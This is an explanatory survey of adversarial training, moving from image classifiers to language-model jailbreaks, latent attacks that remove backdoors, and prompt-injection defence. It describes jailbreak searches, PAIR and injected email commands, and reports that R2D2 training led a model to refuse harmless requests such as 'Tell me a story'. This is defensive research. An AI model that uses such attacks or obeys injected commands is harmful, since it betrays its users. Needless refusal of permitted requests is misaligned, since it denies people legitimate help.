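Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to run the network but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Adversarial training alone does better than 30%. The developers had trained the combined network on a fairly weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

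Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, and the developers thought an attack over a larger set of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, which reduced the defended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from the reported 32.8% to zero.

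The two remaining defences both trained on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims about either. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Cascade adversarial training, a variant that needs less compute, kept only about 15% even when attacks were allowed to change the images half as much, compared with over 70% for PGD training at that limit.

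### The rule for testing a defence

Athalye and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a defence must also try to break it with an adaptive attack. The tester designs this attack after the defence is fully specified, uses full knowledge of how it works, and respects only the limits in the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change). If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to attack the new version. Limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps is not a meaningful restriction, because a defence that only makes attacks slower to compute is no more robust.

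They also recommend trying several attacks on each picture and counting the network as wrong if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. A tester who reports only the best single attack will report 50% accuracy, although an attacker who tries both will fool the network on every picture.

A direct attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist if a transferred attack beats it, as happened on the masked Inception v3 network. The same is true of a multi-step attack that does worse than a one-step attack, and of any attack that fails on some pictures even when the permitted change is unlimited.

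Researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but often did it poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one using only known techniques. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argue that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Researchers later applied adaptive testing to defences for language models.

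### AutoAttack

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how much an automated test can still find. Its test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Two are improved versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best picture found so far. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

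The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they try to raise. The usual one, cross-entropy, has almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident. A developer can produce this confidence by multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000, which leaves every answer unchanged. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that does not depend on the scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

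Here z_y is the score of the correct label, the maximum is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 gives −4,000/8,000, which is still −0.5. In the tests, one CIFAR-10 network was 89.5% accurate against the cross-entropy version of the attack and 0.0% accurate against a version that used the new loss.

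Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. The most robust networks overall used variations of the same training, but several variations with higher claimed robustness turned out to be weaker than the original.

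Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It can show that a defence is weak, but a good score does not show that the defence is strong. *RobustBench* is a public leaderboard with more than 120 models. Its maintainers score every model with AutoAttack and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where the AutoAttack score looks too high.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

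PGD training had also made the CIFAR-10 network less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, however much data the developer has, and proved this for an artificial classification task.

In this task the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each of which is random noise shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. Any one of them barely helps predict the label, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on this average.

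An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

In this setup, no classifier can do well both on ordinary data and under attack. In ordinary data, the strong feature and the weak average disagree about 5% of the time, and when they do, the average is nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the average wrong in about 95% of cases. A classifier that follows the strong feature in only a fifth of those cases is right 19% of the time. In general, Tsipras and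 colleagues proved that if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most δ · p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature (here 0.95).

The proof applies to this task and may not apply to photographs. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could do the same. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe part of their accuracy to such features and lose it when they are trained not to use them. They also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a small improvement. With more data, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial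 training reduced accuracy.

Developers have still not eliminated this loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design, and every robust network scored lower than its counterpart. The gap was 4.8 to 7.8 points in the directly matched pairs.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into something a developer can adjust. They divided a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

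robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between labels for a permitted change to push them across. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network has a robust error of 56.0%, made up of 12.9 points of natural error and 43.1 points of boundary error.

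Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. For two labels, +1 and −1, it minimises

E[ φ(f(x) · y) + max_{x′} φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's score for the picture x, and its sign determines the predicted class. The function φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises, such as the logistic loss. The maximum is over all pictures x′ within the permitted distance ε of x.

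The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the score on the clean picture has the same sign as the label. The second term is large when the scores on the clean and attacked pictures have opposite signs. It does not use the correct label, so this attacker tries to change the classifier's answer whether or not that answer was right. Lowering the second term pushes the boundary away from the training pictures.

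The developer sets the balance between accuracy and robustness with λ, and a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. For example, if the label is +1, the clean score is 1.0 and the attacked score is −0.5, the first term of the logistic loss is 0.31 for any λ, while the second is 0.97 when λ is 1 and 2.13 when λ is 0.25. When the weight on robustness is extreme, the classifier gives every picture the same answer, which no attack can change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for more than two labels, in which the second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between two lists of label probabilities.

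In the AutoAttack tests, the TRADES network was 84.9% accurate on ordinary pictures and 53.1% accurate under attack. It was 2.2 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but 9.0 points more accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues also won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions, with an entry based on TRADES.

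### Changes the training left out

In all of these results, the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested other kinds of attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks with ε = 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, half the usual limit, and it was 71.0% accurate against such attacks. They then let the attacker choose, for each picture, between this attack and one that limits the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm), which allows drastic changes to a few colour values. Accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the alternative was to rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy was 8.7%.

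Training on both kinds of attack recovered much of the lost accuracy. For each training picture, Tramèr and Boneh generated an attack of each kind and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. Accuracy against an attacker who could also choose between the two kinds rose to 61.1% for the two pixel attacks and 65.7% for pixel changes and rotations. Networks trained and tested on only one of the pixel attacks reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network that matched both results could have reached at most 66.2% against an attacker who could choose between them.

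An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change, for example by rotating the image half as far and changing the pixels half as much. This reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the network had trained on both kinds. Each kind of attack that the developer adds to training also increases the computation required.

Tramèr and Boneh used a version of the artificial task above to show why one network may be unable to resist every kind of attack. An attacker who can change every feature, but only slightly, can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker limited by the sum of the changes can reverse the strong feature but not thousands of weak ones. They proved that, for suitable limits, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer.

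On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that training on PGD, a strong multi-step attack, can produce gradient masking, which researchers had previously associated with one-step training. Their network, like the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, learned to compare single pixels with a threshold. A black pixel has no effect on such a network until its value passes the threshold. An attacker who may change a few pixels a lot can pass it, but the gradient is zero until that point, so PGD does not find the attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on three kinds of pixel attack at once, and it appeared robust until they tried attacks that do not use gradients. Its accuracy against all three kinds was then about 50%.

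### Robust overfitting and the collapse of one-step training

The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on attacked training pictures but little more than 60% on attacked test pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied this gap in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. They found that during adversarial training, robustness on test pictures peaks partway through and then declines, while robustness on the training pictures keeps improving. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, long training usually does little harm to accuracy on new pictures.

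The simple remedy is to stop training at the peak, which requires held-out images to locate it. Rice and colleagues reported that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improvements claimed for newer algorithms, including TRADES. The AutoAttack results are consistent with this. Rice's network kept 53.4% accuracy and the TRADES network 53.1%, although Rice's network was also wider.

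One-step training can cause a more sudden form of overfitting. In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that one-step training can work on CIFAR-10 if each attack starts from a random point and training stops in time. Their network was 43.2% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the PGD-trained network. But if training goes on too long or the step is too large, robustness against multi-step attacks can drop to nearly zero within a single pass through the data. The network has then learned to resist only the one-step attack, as in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

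The risk grows with the size of the permitted change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses AutoAttack to compare the two kinds of training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Permitted change (of 255) | One-step training (N-FGSM) | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| 16 | 10.3% | 10.9% |
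| 32 | 0.0% | 4.1% |

At the two smaller limits, the method that uses less compute scores at most about a point below PGD training. At the largest limit it fails completely, although PGD training also achieves little there.

### More data and more compute

Overfitting suggests that robust training needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In a simple model where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values.

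Extra data helped in practice. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and researchers first added unlabelled photographs from elsewhere and later pictures made by image generators. A 2023 network trained with 50 million synthetic pictures is at the top of a copy of the *RobustBench* table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
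|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% | 31.8 |
| Training with additional data, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2 |
| 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 22.2 |
| Scaled-up training, 2024 | about 94% | about 74% | about 20 |

The last row is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data. They extrapolated that robustness would rise slowly and level off near 90%, and judged it impractical to improve it much by scaling alone. Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. When the researchers showed people pictures that had fooled their best network, people also disagreed with the original label on some of them, because the attack had changed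 what the picture appeared to show. The researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%.

Making a network larger without other changes brings only modest gains. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces leaderboard entries from March 2026 for two networks from one project. The 28-layer network scores 63.4% under AutoAttack, and the 70-layer network, which is also wider, scores 66.1%.

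The 2024 result of about 74% may no longer be the record in 2026, but it is a fair guide to what adversarial training can do on this benchmark after years of work. It is about 20 points below the same network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, and further below the 99.4% that *VanillaBench* gives for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it is hard to scale, lowers accuracy and works only against the kinds of attack used in training.

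### Certified defences

Certified defences replace testing with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A slight change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so a clear majority guarantees that the label will survive small changes, and a larger majority guarantees it against larger ones. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. The certified changes are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, about enough to move one colour value by half its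 range. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large changes, although the network that best resisted AutoAttack on MNIST was trained for certification. A certificate also covers only the changes it was computed for. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. Its changes are larger than the certified size but still hard to see, and the altered picture can receive its own certificate for the wrong label.

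## From images to text: adversarial training of language models, 2016–2024

Every image method, from FGSM to randomised smoothing, depends on a picture being a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly without changing what the picture shows. Text lacks this property, and a language model's response is harder to mark right or wrong than an image classifier's label. Adapting adversarial training to text took most of a decade, and researchers first used it to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks.

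### What changes when the input is text

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, just as with pixels. But a step along that gradient leads to a point that does not correspond to any token, so the result cannot be written as text. The attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap. A gradient-guided token search therefore uses the gradient to list promising swaps, runs the model on each, keeps the best one and repeats.

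Searching for adversarial text is slow. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^90 forms, and the search tries a tiny fraction of them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues reported in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that the leading search method of the time needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

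Text has no counterpart to ε, the limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel. Changing one letter turns "do not reply to the bank" into "do now reply to the bank", and two sentences without a word in common can make the same request. Jain and colleagues add that a limit on visible changes would do little, because people don't usually check what goes into a language model. The only hard limit is how much text the model can take in. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead.

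The output differs too. An attack on an image classifier usually succeeds if it produces any wrong label. An attack on a language model usually aims at a particular response, such as the opening words of an answer the model should have refused to give, and the developer has to decide what the model should say instead. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training on images smooths a model's output, so that similar inputs get the same answer, while training against this kind of attack on a language model therefore restricts what the model will output, whatever the input.

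### Changing embeddings to improve accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the problem of discrete tokens by attacking the embeddings directly. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and changed it by

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The method is close to FGSM, but it limits the total length of the change rather than the change to each number. Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could make any change of length ε negligible by learning very large embeddings.

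Miyato and colleagues used the method to keep the classifier from overfitting. They described it as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because no attacker can submit a text whose embeddings match no words. On the IMDB film reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of a similar size helped less than any of the adversarial methods.

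The 5.91% came from a variant called virtual adversarial training. It adds a term to the loss that measures how far the classifier's label probabilities on the altered text differ from those on the original text. This term needs no labels because the classifier's own output on the original text serves as the target, so the training could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. TRADES later used a similar term for images.

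Later work on embeddings mostly had the same aim. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports a further drop in the error rate on sentiment classification, from 6.12% to 6.08%.

### Human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) returned to security and set no limit on how far an attack could depart from ordinary text. They wanted a story generator that never describes a character being injured. A language model continued a three-sentence excerpt with a fourth sentence, and a classifier rejected any continuation it flagged as introducing an injury. Paid contractors acted as attackers and could write any excerpt and continuation, provided that a reader would see an injury and the classifier gave a score below 0.05.

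Ziegler and colleagues collected attacks in three rounds and, after each round, retrained the classifier on all the attacks collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The tool computed its highlights from the gradient, much as an automatic token search does, but a person chose the words and could check that the injury was still there.

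This approach needs a lot of human labour. Contractors had to label the attacks as well as write them, because changing a word can add an injury to the text or remove one, whereas an attacked picture could keep its original label.

| Average time to find a successful attack | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

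Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work, and the injuries that still got through were less blatant. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, so a test on those stories could not have revealed the improvement. A contractor could still defeat the classifier in under half an hour, which is far from the reliability that Ziegler and colleagues were aiming for.

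### Training on known attacks

By 2023, attackers had programs that could automatically search for jailbreaks of chat models. Jain and colleagues studied an attack that adds 20 seemingly random tokens to a harmful request. Finding the tokens took 513,000 model evaluations across two models. The researchers considered it computationally infeasible to run this search inside a training loop. By comparison, PGD training on CIFAR-10 takes seven gradient steps for each attacked image.

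As a substitute, they trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to refuse harmful prompts from a collection that people had written to test a chatbot. These prompts made up a fifth of the examples used to fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | The same, with the optimised tokens | Quality score on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
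| Instructions and harmful prompts | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful prompts added in a second stage | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training had almost no effect on the attack, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training itself. The attacks were static, and the model had barely learned to refuse harmful requests even without the optimised tokens, so an attack had little resistance to overcome.

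Jain and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the harmful response while raising that of the refusal. The model then answered most prompts by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share of harmful prompts, the model repeated a single token for almost every prompt. Training only on harmful prompts had a similar result, a model that refused everything. Later methods guard against this, usually by mixing in ordinary requests.

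The computation that token search requires also hinders attackers. The optimised tokens look like gibberish, and a filter that measures how improbable a text is caught nearly all of them, though it would also have blocked about one in ten ordinary prompts. When Jain and colleagues made the search look for fluent text as well, the attack soon became less effective than making the harmful request on its own. They warned that a better search method for text might remove this advantage for defenders.

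### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues made token search cheap enough to use during training. HarmBench is mainly a test, with 510 harmful behaviours on which they compared 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. It also introduced a training method called R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the harmful response it is meant to produce, and repeats these steps:

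1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of token search against the current model.
3. Adjust the model's weights using the improved attacks and some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 adjustments, restart a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

R2D2 saves GPU time by improving existing attacks instead of starting each search afresh. A full search took 20 minutes for one attack on one A100, a GPU widely used for AI, so eight new attacks for each of the 500 training steps would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. The R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Szegedy and colleagues had also kept a pool of attacks for MNIST, but they replaced old attacks with new ones instead of improving them.

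The loss has three parts:

L = −log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(t_refusal | x) + L_ordinary

Here x is the attack, f is the model's probability for a response, t is the harmful response and t_refusal is a fixed refusal. The first term grows as the harmful response becomes more likely, from 0.11 at a probability of 0.1 to 2.30 at a probability of 0.9. The second term trains the model to refuse, and the third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations.

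Token search succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model and a similar training recipe, and the R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr against every attack tested. As with images, the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the ones used in training, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a readable prompt. Averaged over all attacks, both Llama 2 chat models were still more robust than the R2D2 model.

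Later in 2024, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that R2D2 also caused heavy over-refusal. They wrote 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like HarmBench's harmful ones. Zephyr answered all of them, but the R2D2 model answered only 42.5%. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to explain how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please", so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. Common benchmarks had not detected this because testers usually run them without the markers that format a prompt as a conversation, and the model seldom refuses without them.

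### Attacking the embeddings for security

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced token search with Miyato's idea of changing embeddings. They let the attacker change each token's embedding by between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. The attack takes ten gradient steps towards a chosen harmful response, as PGD does with pixels. The first of their two training methods, CAT, resembles R2D2. It raises the probability of a refusal, lowers that of the harmful response, and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

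The second method, CAPO, is a form of preference optimisation. This kind of training raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. CAPO computes

h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². Here y is the refusal, ŷ the harmful response, δ the attack on the embeddings, f the model in training and f₀ the reference model. The developer chooses β. If β is 0.25, the loss is zero when h is 2, which means that the model under attack favours the refusal over the harmful response about 7.4 times as strongly as the original model does without an attack.

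The reference model receives the prompt without the attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave it the attacked version, training became unstable. They suspect that the reference model's probability for the refusal is roughly right on the clean prompt, which makes it a good baseline. CAPO doesn't require training on ordinary conversations, because staying close to the reference model keeps the trained model from refusing everything.

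An attack on embeddings takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model, while each update of an attack in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a full training run with R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as one with CAPO. The true ratio may be smaller, because they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500.

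Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with three kinds of attack on ordinary text: token search, an evolutionary search over whole prompts, and PAIR. The results for two small models depended heavily on the model and the method.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | Token search succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | PAIR succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
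| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 64% | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |

CAPO resisted PAIR much better than CAT did, but it made Mistral refuse about a third of harmless requests. Each attack success rate is based on only 40 harmful requests, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The models also had some of R2D2's sensitivity to how a request is worded.

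It is surprising that this training works, because its changes to embeddings are probably too small to ever reach the embedding of another token, so the training attacks include nothing that a person could type. In PGD training on images, by contrast, the training attacks are of the same kind as those in the test. To check that the attacks were responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without them, and Gemma, a small Google model, became no more robust. Across a few versions of Gemma, resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to token search were also almost perfectly correlated. This is evidence that, for jailbreaks, robustness to embedding attacks carries over to attacks made of real tokens, but it may not do so for other kinds of attack.

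### Attacking hidden activations

A language model processes embeddings through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its hidden activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to these activations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They reasoned that models represent text more abstractly in these layers, so attacking the activations might help training remove an unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than attacking the input.

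Write f for the part of the model before the attack and g for the part after it. The attacker and the developer then solve

attacker: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

developer: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where ỹ is the harmful response, y the refusal and θ the weights. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training only pushed the model away from the correct response, but this one pushes it towards a particular harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD, with a separate limit at each of four layers spread evenly through the network. They changed only the activations for the prompt, because the attacker and the developer need different responses to follow it.

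They added this to refusal training and to embedding attacks like those of Xhonneux and colleagues. The success rates for Meta's Llama 3 8B were as follows.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
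| Token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The combined training took about nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These figures combine the effects of the latent and embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues separated the two on Llama 2, where adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. On that model, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, the more useful measure of a developer's savings.

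Latent attacks can also help remove backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Developers who don't know the trigger have trouble finding an input to train on, but they can search for activations that produce the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors. In one of them, a score for harmless behaviour when the trigger was present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference optimisation alone, and to 2.7 when latent attacks were added.

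The method is hard to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of data, layers and attack size made a large difference. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they still found prompts by hand that got past their Llama 3 model.

### The min-max problem for prompt injection

This work on security, from Ziegler's stories to latent attacks, aimed to prevent harmful output. In jailbreak training, a developer can pair every attack with the same refusal, which makes it easy to train the model to refuse too often by mistake. Refusal is usually the wrong response to prompt injection. A user who asks for a summary of the day's email should get the summary even if one message contains an attack.

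Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LocalAlign*, divide the model's input into a trusted command and untrusted data, and let the attacker change only the data. With this division, the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues becomes

min_θ E[ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ; p, d ⊕ a, y*) ], with y* drawn from π₀(· | p, d)

The symbols have the following meanings in the inbox example:

- p is the trusted prompt, which here is the request for a summary together with the operator's instructions.
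- d is the untrusted data without an attack, meaning the day's messages.
- a is the text that the attacker inserts, and d ⊕ a is the data with that text in it.
- A is the set of texts the attacker may insert.
- π₀ is the undefended model, before any adversarial training.
- y* is the correct response, which is the summary that π₀ writes when the attack is absent.
- L is the loss of the model with weights θ on this response, for instance the negative logarithm of its probability.
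- E is the average over prompts, data and correct responses.

Chen and colleagues derive the correct response from two requirements for an ideal model. It should respond to an input with an injection exactly as it would if the injection were removed, and it should respond to clean input exactly as the undefended model does. Together these give

π_ideal(· | p, d ⊕ a) = π₀(· | p, d)

Developers can compute the target, which is the undefended model's answer to the clean input. They have the undefended model because training starts from it, and they have the clean input because they insert the injections themselves. They therefore don't need people to label attacks, as Ziegler's contractors did, and they don't have to use one stock refusal as the target. Virtual adversarial training also used a model's answer to clean input as its target, but it took that answer from the model being trained rather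 than from a frozen copy.

This target also has drawbacks. If the undefended model summarises an email badly, the defended model learns to make the same mistake. It also learns to act as though the injection were not there, so it would not warn the user.

| | Image classifier | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed attacks | A change of at most ε to each pixel | Any instruction inserted in the untrusted data |
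| Who controls the input | The attacker can change every part of it slightly | The user and operator control the prompt, and the attacker controls only the inserted text |
| Correct output | The picture's original label | The undefended model's response to the same input without the injection |
| Inner search | Gradient steps on the pixels | A search over text, by exchanging tokens or with an attacker model |
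| Loss | Loss on one label | Loss on a whole response, often with a term that makes the attacker's preferred response less likely |

The inner search can have one of two goals. An attacker who maximises L as written looks for any text that makes the correct summary less likely, including text that merely confuses the model. Gong and colleagues describe a more realistic attacker, who looks for data that makes one chosen response most likely, such as a command to forward the bank's message. Training against this second attacker focuses on hijacking and may leave the model easy to confuse.

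For text, the set A has no natural boundary. For images, ε defines a box, and if PGD finds no damaging picture from many starting points, that is evidence about the whole box. An attacker who injects text can choose any wording, of any length up to the input limit. As Gong and colleagues point out, the attacker can also choose any goal, including a harmless-looking answer such as a recommendation for a different product. A low training loss is therefore evidence about the kinds of attack the search can find, but much weaker evidence about other attacks.

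Developers also have to leave some texts out of A. If an email states that a meeting has moved to five o'clock, the summary should change. If the developer treated that sentence as an attack, the correct response would be a summary that ignores it, and training would teach the model to disregard information it should use. Gong and colleagues therefore require that each inserted text be a command and that the response discouraged in training be a direct answer to it. The distinction between information and commands is not always clear, since a sentence such as "the meeting has moved, so please tell everyone" contains both.

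The variety of goals adds to the computation. *DataSentinel* (2025) treats training an injection detector as a min-max problem, alternating between finding attacks that evade the detector and retraining it on them. In principle, each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task needs its own search, so 1,000 of each would require a million searches. *DataSentinel* reduces this number by drawing only one attacker's task at random in each round.

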